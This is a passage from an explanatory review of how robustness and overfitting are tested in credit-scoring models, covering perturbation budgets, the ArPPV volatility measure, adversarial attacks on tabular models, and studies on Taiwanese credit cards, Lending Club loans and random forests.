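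Married and single customers had default rates of 23.5% and 21.2%, a smaller difference than between customers with university and graduate school education. But the scaling puts married and single 0.97 apart, because no other pair of marital-status categories differs much more. Prakash R and colleagues used a 20% budget for three categorical variables, which allows a total distance of 0.6. If the variables are weighted equally, the formula rules out any change of sex and any change between married and single, so the test wouldn't show whether a model depended heavily on either.

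*Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* uses simpler rules. If a variable's categories have no natural order, a value switches to any of the others with equal probability. If they are ordered, the probability of switching to another category falls exponentially with its distance. For example, at a decay rate of 1, a value at the bottom of a three-level scale that changes has a 73% chance of moving up one level and a 27% chance of moving up two. These rules don't depend on outcomes in the training data, but someone has to choose the order and the decay rate.

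### Adding noise to a compressed version of the data

Shen and colleagues propose a model-based alternative that uses the data to determine how variables should move together. They compress each record into fewer numbers using a form of principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that account for most of the variation. In their test on simulated credit data, they compressed 21 variables into 10 numbers, then trained XGBoost models to reconstruct the original variables from those numbers. To perturb a record, they add noise to its compressed version and reconstruct the variables from the result.

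The reconstruction is imperfect, so Shen and colleagues correct for its error. Suppose a borrower earns $50,000, but the reconstruction gives $47,000 without noise and $47,600 with it. Using $47,600 directly would count as a fall of $2,400 because of the reconstruction error, even though the noise raised the figure by $600. They instead add only that $600 to the borrower's actual income, so the perturbed income is $50,600.

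For some variables, the resulting changes are about the same size across the range, as with raw noise. For the amount past due, which is close to zero for most borrowers, they are much smaller at the low end, as with quantile noise. Shen and colleagues suggest noise of between 1% and 10% of each compressed number's standard deviation. The method can still produce impossible values, such as a negative number of credit inquiries, which the tester has to correct afterwards. Some account balances also moved a lot even when the noise was small, perhaps because 10 numbers were too few to describe them. The XGBoost models that reconstruct the data can turn small noise into large changes, so a tester might blame the model under test for a large change in output when its input had changed a lot.

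### Sensitivity and instability

A good model should respond to its inputs, so some movement in its predictions is a sign that it has learned something. Take three invented models that predict default from income, where incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000. The flat model gives everyone the same probability. The steady model lowers the risk by half a percentage point for every extra $1,000, and suppose this is correct. The rippled model has the same trend plus fitted noise, in the form of waves that rise and fall by two percentage points and repeat every $4,000. Raw perturbation gives approximately these results:

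| Model | ArPPV at 5% budget | ArPPV at 50% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| Rippled | 0.017 | 0.054 |

At a 5% budget, the rippled model is more than three times as volatile as the steady one. At 50%, a typical change in income is $10,000, and nearly all the movement in predictions comes from the real relation between income and default. Both models therefore score worse for correctly reflecting that relation, and the test barely distinguishes them. The flat model scores best at both budgets, even though it is useless for predicting default.

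Small budgets reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the true risk fell by 1.7 percentage points for every $1,000, a correct model would have an ArPPV of 0.017 at a 5% budget, the same as the rippled model. Prakash R and colleagues suggest two ways to tell proper sensitivity from instability. The first is to plot the model's average prediction against one variable and see whether volatile areas coincide with changes that make sense, such as a jump in risk after a missed payment. The second is to count how often the prediction reverses direction within a small neighbourhood. If volatility is high but there are no reversals, they attribute it to sensitivity. (They define the count by changes in the second derivative, though a reversal of direction is a change of sign in the first.)

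Neither check is conclusive. The first section's jagged model never reversed direction between 40% and 41% credit utilisation, so its steep rise would count as sensitivity under the second check, even though the true risk was the same at both points. And if moderate users of credit really are the safest, a correct model has to reverse direction somewhere. A steep step is justified only if new borrowers on its two sides actually default at different rates.

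ArPPV also has no natural threshold for an acceptable score, and Prakash R and colleagues recommend it mainly for comparing models. A fair comparison requires the same data, the same noise, and models whose probabilities match actual default rates about equally well. The last condition is needed because moving every prediction halfway towards 0.2 would halve ArPPV without changing the ranking of applicants or, with a suitably adjusted cut-off, any lending decision.

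Measuring performance on the perturbed data avoids this problem. Shen and colleagues average the AUC over ten perturbed copies of the test data. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* suggests a more cautious summary, such as the 25th percentile of the scores from many perturbed datasets. The paper's stated aim is to find stable models, but its method picks the model with the highest summary score, so a volatile model can be selected if it performs well enough.

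### Adversarial tests

An adversarial test searches for the most damaging change instead of drawing changes at random. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) gives the formal definition of adversarial risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(h(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. The formula averages over borrowers but takes the worst case for each one. Trying many random changes and keeping the largest effect can fall far short of that worst case. In the first section's example of a model that adds up 100 inputs, the largest of 100 random attempts would shift the total by only about $27\delta$ on average, while an adversary could shift it by $100\delta$. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) advises evaluators to report both average and worst-case results,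 which seems sensible because the two can differ so much.

For logistic regression and neural networks, the tester can use the gradient to find damaging changes, because it shows which way to move each input to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every input in that direction by the maximum amount allowed. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

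These attacks can change details in a credit file that no applicant could. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used nearly 400,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club and let attackers change only income, debt-to-income ratio, two measures of revolving credit, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. Under this restriction, the one-step and many-step attacks lowered AUC from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.87 across three types of model. In trial runs without it, the one-step attack lowered AUC to 0.78 and the many-step attack to 0.74.

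They allowed much larger input changes than those used for ArPPV. They rescaled each variable to run from 0 to 1 and allowed changes of 0.1, a tenth of the variable's range. Incomes in the raw data went up to $8.7 million, with a standard deviation of about $62,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values, but even if they had capped incomes at $500,000, an applicant could have misstated their income by $50,000. These results are relevant to fraud but not to small recording errors.

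Gradients don't help testers attack decision trees, because a tree's predictions are constant between splits. Testers have to query the tree model repeatedly or reuse an attack designed for another model, and their choice can greatly change the measured robustness. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, a random forest scored 64.6 on clean Lending Club data. An attack designed against the forest reduced this to 27.5, but one designed against a neural network reduced it to 7.8. The first attack alone would have greatly overstated the forest's robustness.

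### Making the changes realistic

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) reviews what makes an altered record realistic. Some variables must stay unchanged, values must have valid types and ranges, and relations between variables must hold. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. Random noise can also break these relations, even if it copies the correlations between variables.

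In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) show how much a robustness result can depend on whether the altered records are realistic. They attacked a gradient-boosting model that detects network intrusions from two numeric and two categorical variables. One standard attack changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but it did so by putting values as high as 247,739 in fields that can only hold 0 or 1. When they forced the altered records into a valid form, the figure fell to 42.9%. They also devised an adjustment that gives unrealistic records very little weight, which reduced the 81.8% to 0.12% but left the 42.9% unchanged.

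But valid changes aren't necessarily small. Their threshold for a realistic change allows both categorical variables to switch at once, and the typical successful record in the 42.9% result changed by about that much. The final score also depends on how they combine the attacks. On a scale where 100 is most robust, the model scored 65 when they averaged over the attacks that respect the data's format and 13 when they took the strongest attack for each goal.

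Other researchers try to imitate the errors that occur in real databases. *CURED* (2026) presents a tool for adding errors that depend on the data, such as clerks recording incomes wrongly more often for self-employed applicants. According to the paper, such error models are often difficult to set up. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) describes tests that corrupt 1% to 50% of the values in a column, but only in the test data. Maurino replaces some values with random ones from anywhere in the variable's range.

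The noise behind ArPPV changes nearly every numeric value a little, whereas a real typing error leaves most fields correct and may get one badly wrong. If 1% of borrowers had their income swapped for that of a random other borrower, the root mean square change would be 14% of a standard deviation, nearly three times that of a 5% budget, even though 99% of incomes would still be correct. Such large errors reduce the accuracy of any model that relies on income, even one that relies on it correctly, much as a large budget does. They are therefore a good guide to how a model will cope with messy data but a poor way to find out whether its prediction surface is jagged.

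## What do the credit-scoring comparisons show?

Prakash R and colleagues devised ArPPV, then used it to check whether a large train–test gap was a concern in a model of credit-card default. The model with the largest gap was the most volatile when they added noise only to numeric variables, but not when they also changed categories such as education. That model predicted best on both clean and perturbed data.

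### Taiwanese credit cards

The dataset covers credit-card customers in Taiwan from April to September 2005 and records which of them defaulted. It has 23 inputs: each customer's credit limit, age, sex, education and marital status, plus six months of repayment status, bill amounts and payments. Prakash R and colleagues trained a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a feedforward neural network, and tuned each to perform as well as possible on validation data. The gaps are therefore of the size that a careful developer might produce:

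| Model | Training AUC | Test AUC | AUC gap | Training log-loss | Test log-loss | Log-loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.008 | 0.447 | 0.456 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.027 | 0.421 | 0.442 | 0.021 |
| XGBoost | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.035 | 0.406 | 0.433 | 0.027 |

The models rank in the same order on both metrics. XGBoost's AUC gap is more than four times logistic regression's, although its relative gap is only 4.5%.

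The gap for logistic regression may be due entirely to chance. Counts in the paper's appendix imply that the test set had about 6,000 customers, of whom roughly 22% would have defaulted. In a sample of that size, chance typically shifts a test AUC by about 0.008. The differences between models are more reliable because all three were tested on the same customers, so much of the chance variation affected them in the same way.

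Prakash R and colleagues then perturbed the test data. With noise in the numeric variables alone and a budget of 5%, they obtained these ArPPV values:

| Type of noise | Logistic regression | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, correlated | 0.422 | 0.499 | 0.521 |
| Raw, independent | 0.378 | 0.426 | 0.456 |
| Adaptive, correlated | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Adaptive, independent | 0.107 | 0.139 | 0.152 |

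In every row, the model with the larger gap is more volatile. The paper doesn't state the units of volatility, but they may be log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its inputs before converting the sum into a probability. They can hardly be probabilities, since 0.422 would then mean that the average customer's predicted risk typically moved by 42 percentage points.

XGBoost was 21% to 42% more volatile than logistic regression, depending on the type of noise, and 4% to 9% more volatile than the neural network. Models with larger gaps between training and test performance were therefore more volatile, but volatility differed much less between models than the gaps did.

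Part of the extra volatility is probably legitimate, because a model that separates defaulters from other customers better has to spread its predictions more widely, and the same noise then tends to move them further. A rough estimate of this effect assumes that ArPPV is in log-odds, that the predictions match actual default rates, and that the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow bell curves of equal width. Under those assumptions, a model with XGBoost's test AUC would have to spread its predictions about 16% more widely than one with logistic regression's, and a model with the neural network's AUC about 10% more widely. That would account for more than half of the extra volatility in the first row of the table and about a third in the last.

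Correlated noise moved the predictions more than independent noise did, by 12% to 17% under the raw method. Correlated noise would hide the instability of the models described in the previous section, which subtract one near-duplicate input from another. The three models here seem mostly to add such inputs together, so errors in the same direction build up.

The order also depended on the budget. Below 5%, XGBoost was the most volatile of the three. As the budget grew, the neural network's volatility rose fastest, and under adaptive noise XGBoost became about as stable as logistic regression.

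### What changed when the categories moved

Prakash R and colleagues also used the pseudo-distance method to change customers' sex, education and marital status. When they changed only these categories, XGBoost was the least volatile model at every budget, despite having the largest gap. Logistic regression came next, and the neural network was the most volatile.

They explain this by what each model relies on. The neural network gave the three categorical variables much more weight than the other models did. If the variables count equally, the formula rules out changes of sex and changes between married and single at the 20% budget used in the main test, so most of the network's extra volatility there must have come from education. A model can depend heavily on education or marital status without having fitted any noise, though a bank might well object to such a model. The train–test gap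 wouldn't reveal this dependence, since new customers have an education level and a marital status too.

The order of the three models therefore depends on the test:

| Test | Most robust to least robust |
|---|---|
| Order that the gap would predict | Logistic regression, neural network, XGBoost |
| Volatility, numeric variables, 5% budget | Logistic regression, neural network, XGBoost |
| Volatility, categorical variables | XGBoost, logistic regression, neural network |
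| Volatility, all variables, raw noise | Logistic regression, XGBoost, neural network |
| Volatility, all variables, adaptive noise | Logistic regression and XGBoost about equal, then neural network |
| Perturbation drop in AUC | Logistic regression, then the other two |
| AUC on perturbed data | XGBoost first |

The two rows for all variables use budgets of 5% for numeric variables and 20% for categories. When Prakash R and colleagues raised both budgets together, XGBoost became more stable than logistic regression, especially under adaptive noise. The neural network remained the least stable throughout.

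The last two rows report performance. XGBoost and the neural network both lost AUC more sharply than logistic regression, which fits the expectation that models with larger gaps are less robust. But XGBoost had the highest AUC on the perturbed data. Under raw noise, its AUC also varied least across perturbed copies of the data.

### How much the Taiwanese result supports

Prakash R and colleagues conclude that XGBoost is not much less robust than the other two models "in spite of the larger gap", and they prefer it to both. XGBoost seems a reasonable choice for a lender whose data are this noisy, because it would rank noisy applications better than the others.

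XGBoost's lead on the perturbed data is weak evidence of robustness, though, because it began 0.033 AUC ahead of logistic regression. If logistic regression had lost 0.005 to noise, XGBoost could have lost 0.037, more than seven times as much, and still finished ahead. Showing that a large gap did no harm would require comparing the drops, and XGBoost's was larger. The volatility figures for numeric variables also cast some doubt on the conclusion. The paper says that XGBoost's volatility is not significantly higher, but it reports no significance test, and volatility 21% to 42% higher than logistic regression's could matter to applicants near the cut-off.

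The evidence for a link between gap and volatility is weak too. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The tests with the four types of noise aren't independent, because they use the same fitted models and customers.

Logistic regression was also likely to rank lowest on both lists whether or not overfitting predicts poor robustness, because it is the least flexible of the three models and can't fit much noise or make sharp turns. Without it, the only question left is whether XGBoost is more volatile than the neural network, and a random guess would be right half the time. The two differed by less than 10% on numeric variables, and their order reversed on categorical ones.

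Even a clear difference in robustness between the XGBoost model and the neural network would be hard to attribute to overfitting. The two models relied on different variables, and XGBoost's predictions change in steps, while a neural network's usually change smoothly. A better test would compare models of the same type that differ mainly in how much they overfit.

### Simulated borrowers

Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated credit data, comparing three XGBoost models, one of which overfits badly. Their study is not an independent replication, because the two papers share three authors (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and Vaughan) and most of the work took place at Wells Fargo.

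The simulation mixed linear and nonlinear effects and generated borrowers with 21 inputs, including mortgage size, recent credit inquiries and the amount past due. The three models differ in tree depth, which is how many times in a row a tree can split the data. With a depth of 1, each tree uses a single variable, so the model adds up separate effects. With a depth of 2, it can also learn how pairs of variables combine. The deepest model can combine up to five variables and has 300 trees instead of 100.

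| Tree depth | Training AUC | Test AUC | AUC gap | Training log-loss | Test log-loss | Log-loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.781 | 0.767 | 0.014 | 0.563 | 0.574 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.772 | 0.033 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.979 | 0.744 | 0.235 | 0.277 | 0.623 | 0.346 |

The depth-5 model ranks its training borrowers almost perfectly but does worse than the other two models on new borrowers. Its AUC gap is about seven times that of the depth-2 model or of XGBoost on the Taiwanese data.

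The results for the two shallower models give some support to the expected link. The depth-2 model, which had the larger gap, started 0.005 ahead of the depth-1 model on clean test data. It fell behind as noise increased under both quantile and model-based perturbation, so it also had the larger drop. Under raw perturbation, however, Shen and colleagues found little difference between the two. They suggest choosing the depth-1 model because it is only slightly less accurate on clean data.

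The depth-5 model performed worse than the depth-1 and depth-2 models at every size of perturbation. This doesn't prove that overfitting made it fragile, because it was already 0.023 behind the depth-1 model and 0.028 behind the depth-2 model before any noise was added, and it would have stayed last if it lost about as much as they did. Shen and colleagues describe the impact of perturbation on it as "similar". There could still be a moderate difference, but a train-test gap seven times as large evidently didn't come with a drop anywhere near seven times as large.

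The recommendation against the depth-5 model is right because the model predicts badly. Its test AUC on clean data was enough to show this, without looking at the gap between training and test performance or running a perturbation test.

### Why a badly overfitted model may have an ordinary drop

Overfitting makes a model's predictions for new borrowers less accurate even when their data are correct. Small errors in those data may move a borrower from one region where the model has fitted noise to another, which changes the prediction but makes it no worse on average. This could explain the surprising result for the depth-5 model.

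The rippled model in the previous section, which adds false waves of two percentage points to the correct trend, shows this exactly. Suppose borrowers are spread evenly along the waves and the noise typically changes income by $1,000. The average squared distance between the prediction and the borrower's true probability of default is then:

| Model | Clean data | Perturbed data | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
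| Steady (correct trend only) | 0 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| Rippled (trend plus fitted noise) | 0.000200 | 0.000225 | 0.000025 |

New borrowers already fall at random points on the waves, so the waves add $0.02^2/2 = 0.0002$ to the mean squared error on clean data. Noise moves the borrowers to other random points, where the waves add the same amount. The whole increase in error under noise comes from the trend, which both models share, so their perturbation drop in mean squared error is the same, although the rippled model's ArPPV is more than three times as high.

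A test that measures only the drop in performance can therefore miss fitted noise completely. Shen and colleagues measured AUC, not how much individual predictions changed, so their results don't show whether the depth-5 model was unusually volatile. I suspect it was, because it had fitted its training data so closely. If so, a small recording error could change the decisions for many applicants near the cut-off, even though the model's overall ranking got only slightly worse.

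This reasoning also suggests why the depth-2 model lost more than the depth-1 model. It had learned how pairs of variables combine, and added noise in either variable can spoil the benefit. A larger drop can therefore be a sign that a model relies on finer but real patterns. But the example is simpler than real data. Perturbation could make an overfitted model's predictions worse as well as different if the fitted noise is concentrated in crowded regions, or if the added noise pushes borrowers into regions with few training records.

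### Home-equity loans and the gap in random forests

The normal size of the gap also depends on the type of model. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) compared many types on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The data describe 10,459 customers who applied for a line of credit secured on their home. The models had to predict whether a customer would fall more than 90 days behind on payments within two years, which about 52% did.

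Their baseline was a traditional scorecard. They sorted each variable into a few bands, merged some by hand where the pattern made no business sense, and fitted a logistic regression to the result. They compared the scorecard with random forests, several kinds of gradient boosting, support vector machines (which find the boundary that best separates two groups) and two systems that build models automatically. They also tried logistic regression with splines, which are smooth curves that let risk rise in one range of a variable and fall in another.

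Bücker and colleagues randomly put 75% of the customers in the training set and the rest in the test set, and measured overfitting by the train–test gap. They singled out random forests as having a gap, which is common for this type of model. The spline regression had the best test AUC, and the more complex models were at most slightly better than the scorecard.

A random forest can have a large gap between training and test AUC simply because of how it works. Each tree trains on a random resample that includes any given borrower about 63% of the time. If the trees keep splitting until each final group contains only one borrower from the resample, every tree that trained on a particular borrower returns that borrower's own outcome. The forest therefore predicts a default probability of at least about 0.63 for a defaulter in the training data and at most about 0.37 for a borrower who repaid.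 All the training defaulters rank above all the other training borrowers, so the training AUC is 1 regardless of the test AUC.

A random forest with a training AUC of 1.0 and a test AUC of 0.75 has a gap of 0.25, larger than that of the depth-5 XGBoost model. Developers can reduce the gap by stopping the trees' growth earlier. Much of it resembles the gap of the lookup table in the second section. It reveals little about how the forest treats a new borrower whose income is recorded slightly wrong, because averaging many trees can smooth out the sharp steps in each one. A validator who applied the same gap limit to every type of model would reject many random forests because of how they fit their training data.

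Bücker and colleagues did not test small perturbations. Their closest test shuffled a whole variable among the customers to measure how much a model relied on it. For one of the gradient-boosting models, shuffling an external risk score lowered AUC from about 0.75 to below 0.72. Shuffling gives most customers a completely different score, so a large fall in AUC shows only that the variable is useful.

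They did use the gap to help decide which models to study further. They kept the scorecard, a support vector machine, a gradient-boosting model and the spline regression, and left out the random forests. This is a sensible way to find a few good candidates, but if people routinely drop models with large gaps before testing their stability, they won't find out whether those models were fragile.

Of the four models Bücker and colleagues kept, only gradient boosting gave an average prediction that reversed direction as the external risk score changed. This happened near the extremes of the score, where there were few customers. The researchers note that the model might have found a real pattern that the others missed or might have overfitted. A single gap between training and test performance for the whole dataset can't distinguish between these explanations, because a few customers at the extremes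 hardly affect it.

### Deliberate changes to loan applications

Other credit studies measure robustness against changes chosen to alter a decision. *Machine learning interpretability for a stress scenario generation in credit scoring* (Bueff, Cytryński and colleagues, 2022) looks for the smallest change to a borrower's data that makes the model misclassify the borrower. It compares logistic regression with gradient boosting on 61,239 unsecured personal loans in the UK, and reports that the decision boundary was "smaller" with some machine-learning models, which suggests that smaller changes could flip those models' decisions.

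This distance depends on both how many borrowers are close to the cut-off and how jagged the model is, so a short distance isn't necessarily a sign of overfitting, as in the factory-town example in the second section.

Niewzwaag and colleagues ran the adversarial attacks on Lending Club loans that the previous section described. Their three models were a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers of 150 units, and a transformer, a more elaborate kind of neural network that learns which inputs to consider together. They repeated the experiment on a much smaller dataset from another lending platform, Prosper. For models with no special defence, the one-step attack had these effects on AUC:

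| Model | Lending Club, clean | Lending Club, attacked | Drop | Prosper, clean | Prosper, attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.905 | 0.864 | 0.041 | 0.702 | 0.666 | 0.036 |
| Neural network | 0.903 | 0.871 | 0.032 | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.110 |
| Transformer | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.036 | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.068 |

Logistic regression had the largest drop on Lending Club, although it is the simplest model and the least able to overfit. The differences between models are small, and the paper's other results suggest they aren't very stable. Under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change needed to flip a decision, the transformer's AUC was 0.872 in one set of results and 0.856 in another. That difference is larger than the difference between any two models' drops in the Lending Club table.

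On Prosper, the neural network's drop was three times that of logistic regression. The contrast was similar under DeepFool, with drops of 0.153 for the neural network and 0.067 for logistic regression. The networks had far less training data on Prosper than on Lending Club. Each test fold had about 3,900 loans, compared with 62,600 for Lending Club, and the training sets would have differed by a similar factor. Flexible models usually overfit more when data are scarce, so you would expect this pattern if overfitting made them fragile.

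Niewzwaag and colleagues report only test scores, so readers can't calculate the gaps from the paper or check whether the neural network's gap was larger on Prosper than on Lending Club. Prosper's variables also predict default much less well than Lending Club's, and the attackers could change a somewhat different set of variables in each dataset.

Even if it was, the result might apply only to adversarial changes. Niewzwaag and colleagues also tested salt-and-pepper noise, which pushes randomly chosen numeric values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories. On Prosper, the noise lowered the neural network's AUC by only 0.008, and the other two models' by even less. On Lending Club, it lowered all three models' AUC by 0.041 to 0.045, at least as much as the one-step attack did. So a model's response to one kind of change was a poor predictor of its response to the other.

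The study also shows that a perturbation drop can be misleading after adversarial training, in which developers add attacked records to the training data as a defence. A neural network trained this way on Lending Club had an AUC of 0.899 on clean data and 0.964 on data altered by the one-step attack. Its drop was therefore negative, which makes it look as though false information helped the network predict.

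The likely reason is that the attacks were designed to make defaulters look safe. Each model correctly classified the same share of borrowers who repaid before and after the attack, to three decimal places, so the attack seems to have changed only the defaulters' records. A model that learns to recognise altered records can therefore use the alteration to identify defaulters. Niewzwaag and colleagues also attribute the improvement to the model learning to recognise a fixed shift in the data. Recognising altered records would help a lender much less if some applicants who exaggerated their income went on to repay, because the exaggeration would no longer distinguish defaulters from other borrowers.

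## When does an overfitted model stay stable?

The Taiwanese study compared different algorithms, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared models built with the same algorithm, using random forests, XGBoost and feedforward neural networks. For each algorithm, they compared the model with the lowest validation error, which had a large gap between training and validation performance, with an alternative that had a smaller gap. When they made small random changes to the inputs, the lowest-error model was about as robust as its alternative for random forests, less robust for XGBoost and more robust for neural networks.

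### Three pairs of models

The data are hourly rental counts from a bicycle-sharing scheme in 2011 and 2012. The models predicted the logarithm of each count from 11 variables, including the weather.

| Algorithm | Model | Training MSE | Validation MSE | Gap | Relative gap | Robustness of best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Best | 0.030 | 0.176 | 0.146 | 83% | Similar to alternative |
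| | Alternative | 0.134 | 0.194 | 0.061 | 31% | |
| XGBoost | Best | 0.045 | 0.149 | 0.104 | 70% | Lower than alternative |
| | Alternative | 0.229 | 0.254 | 0.026 | 10% | |
| Neural network | Best | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.068 | 41% | Higher than alternative |
| | Alternative | 0.140 | 0.175 | 0.035 | 20% | |

On this logarithmic scale, a mean squared error of 0.149 means that a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

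The random forests make the fairest comparison. The alternative's validation error was only 10% higher than the best forest's, but its gap was less than half as large, so the two differed mainly in how closely they fitted the training data. The best forest was no less robust to noise than the alternative, which suggests that a large gap doesn't make forests fragile.

The alternative model may have been more stable because it underfitted, so the XGBoost result may not show that overfitting did harm. The alternative's validation error was 71% higher, and even its training error was higher than the best model's validation error, so it had missed real patterns. Suppose rentals jump at the start of the morning rush. A model that has learned this will make large errors if the test moves the recorded hour from 7 to 8, while a model that predicts a gentle rise through the morning has less accuracy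 to lose.

The neural networks also differed in size and training method. The best one had 512 units in its first layer, while the alternative had 256. The best one trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units (here 20%) at each training step, while the alternative used a penalty on large weights. A network that has learned to predict with some units missing may also be less affected by noisy inputs, so dropout could explain why the best network was more robust despite its larger gap.

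Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe these results only in words. They don't say how much noise they added, or whether "more robust" means a smaller perturbation drop or better performance on the perturbed data. The best neural network performed slightly better before the noise was added, so it could have performed better on the perturbed data even if its drop was slightly larger. They also tested only six of the 14,674 models they fitted to the bicycle data. Measuring the perturbation drop of a few hundred would have shown whether it tends to rise with the gap. They didn't run the test on their two loan datasets, where the best models' relative gaps were only 3% to 21%.

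They conclude that nobody should judge robustness from the gap alone. Two of the three pairs support this modest claim.

### Why random forests have large gaps

The best random forest's relative gap of 83% sounds alarming, but it is almost exactly what you would expect from the way forests train.

In a fully grown forest, whose trees split down to single records, the 63% of trees that trained on record $i$ return its own outcome, $y_i$. The other 37% missed it, because a resample of $n$ records leaves out any given one with probability $(1-1/n)^n$. If those trees predict $g_i$ on average, the forest predicts

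$$\hat{y}_i = 0.63\,y_i + 0.37\,g_i$$

and its error on that record is $0.37(y_i-g_i)$. To the trees that missed it, record $i$ is new data, so $y_i-g_i$ should be about as large as the forest's error on new records. Squaring 0.37 gives 0.14. The training MSE is therefore about 14% of the test MSE, and the relative gap is about 86%, whether the forest predicts well or badly.

The best bicycle forest allowed final groups of one record, but it also limited trees to 17 successive splits, which would have left some groups larger. That could explain the small difference between 83% and 86%. The alternative forest required at least nine records in each group, so a record's own outcome had much less influence on its prediction. This cut the relative gap to 31% but slightly increased the validation error.

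The same thing happens with yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a borrower with a true default probability of 0.2 defaults, so the training outcome is 1. The trees trained on this borrower predict 1, and the rest predict 0.2, the average outcome for similar borrowers. The forest predicts $0.632 \times 1 + 0.368 \times 0.2 = 0.71$. If the borrower had repaid, the prediction would have been 0.07. For new applicants with the same true risk, predictions scatter around 0.2, because no tree was trained on their outcomes.

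A new applicant whose record exactly matched the defaulter's would also get 0.71, because the forest gives identical records the same prediction. The forest's predictions spike at that record, and the effect on new applicants depends on how wide the spike is.

Resampling alone wouldn't make it narrow. If credit utilisation were the only input, each tree would give a new applicant the outcome of the nearest borrower in its resample. If the defaulter used 40% of her credit and the next borrower used 41%, an applicant at 40.2% would be closest to the defaulter in every tree that trained on her, so that applicant would also get a prediction of about 0.71.

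With many inputs, different trees may group the applicant with different borrowers, because each split uses only a random subset of the variables. One tree may group the applicant with someone who has a similar income, and another with someone who has similar bills. The prediction then averages the outcomes of many borrowers. If it averages $m$ of them equally, and each has a true risk of 0.2, it typically differs from 0.2 by $\sqrt{0.16/m}$, which is 0.4 for one borrower, 0.1 for 16 and 0.04 for 100. A small error in the applicant's income replaces only some of these borrowers, so the prediction usually moves less than a single tree's would.

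### How far the fitted noise spreads

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) call such a surface "spiked-smooth" in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*. Interpolating classifiers give every training record its observed label, even when that label is noise. A fully grown random forest is one, and so is AdaBoost if it runs for long enough. AdaBoost is an early form of boosting that gives more weight to the records its previous trees got wrong.

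One argument is that fitting noise can do little harm if it affects the model's predictions only very close to the noisy data. If a straight line has to fit one wildly wrong record, its predictions change everywhere. A curve can bend sharply to pass through that record and follow the true pattern elsewhere, so its predictions are wrong only near the record.

They tested this on simulated data with no pattern to learn. They spread 400 training points over a square and gave 20% of them, chosen at random, the label −1 and the rest +1. The best possible rule predicts +1 everywhere. All three of the methods they compared fitted the training labels perfectly, but they predicted +1 over different shares of the square:

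| Method | Share of square with the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (copy the label of the closest training point) | 79% |
| AdaBoost | 87% |
| Random forest | 94% |

Individual trees tended to put the −1 points in thin strips. The strips differed from tree to tree and overlapped mainly near the −1 points, so the majority vote removed most of the strips' area elsewhere.

The spikes mattered even less with more inputs. Wyner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 inputs and 5,000 training points, then checked the predictions at 10,000 new random points. The forest differed from the best rule at one of these points, and AdaBoost differed at eight after 1,000 rounds. If new data have the same 20% of −1 labels, the forest's error rate is zero in training and about 20% on new data, a gap of about 20 percentage points. Yet small random changes to the new points would hardly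 ever change the forest's predictions, because it would almost certainly predict +1 at the changed points too.

They also gave AdaBoost a harder test, with new points placed 0.1 away from each of the 1,000 training points labelled −1. With 20 inputs, this means changing each one by about 0.022, or 8% of its standard deviation. The test therefore closely resembles a perturbation test with a budget of 8%, except that it starts from points where the model fitted noise. The nearest-neighbour method got all of these new points wrong. AdaBoost made many more errors on them than on random points, but its errors kept falling as they added trees, long after it had fitted the training data perfectly.

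A test on real data used recordings of 5,404 spoken vowels, with 100 of the training labels reversed. The reversals raised the random forest's test error from 9.4% to 10.0%, AdaBoost's from 9.0% to 10.2% and the nearest-neighbour method's from 10.5% to 12.6%. As AdaBoost added trees, it correctly labelled a growing share of the neighbourhood around each of two example records with reversed labels. This neighbourhood check is closer to a perturbation test than the error rates are, because the error rates measure only the effect of noise in the training labels.

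Wyner and colleagues conclude that boosting should use large trees and no regularisation. In one of their simulations, AdaBoost with single-split trees fitted the training data less closely than AdaBoost with large trees, but it departed from the best rule at 141 of 1,000 new points, compared with 116 for the large trees. In Shen and colleagues' simulated credit data, however, the deepest XGBoost model had by far the largest gap between training and test performance, and the worst test AUC. The two studies used different algorithms and data, and they also measured success differently, since Wyner and colleagues counted yes-or-no decisions while Shen and colleagues measured AUC.

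### Stable decisions and unstable probabilities

A forest's decisions can be stable even when its predicted probabilities are not. Suppose its predictions for applicants with a true risk of 0.2 typically vary by 0.1 because of fitted noise. They will hardly ever cross 0.5, so a test based on majority votes would show almost no instability. But if a lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.25, small recording errors could change many of its decisions.

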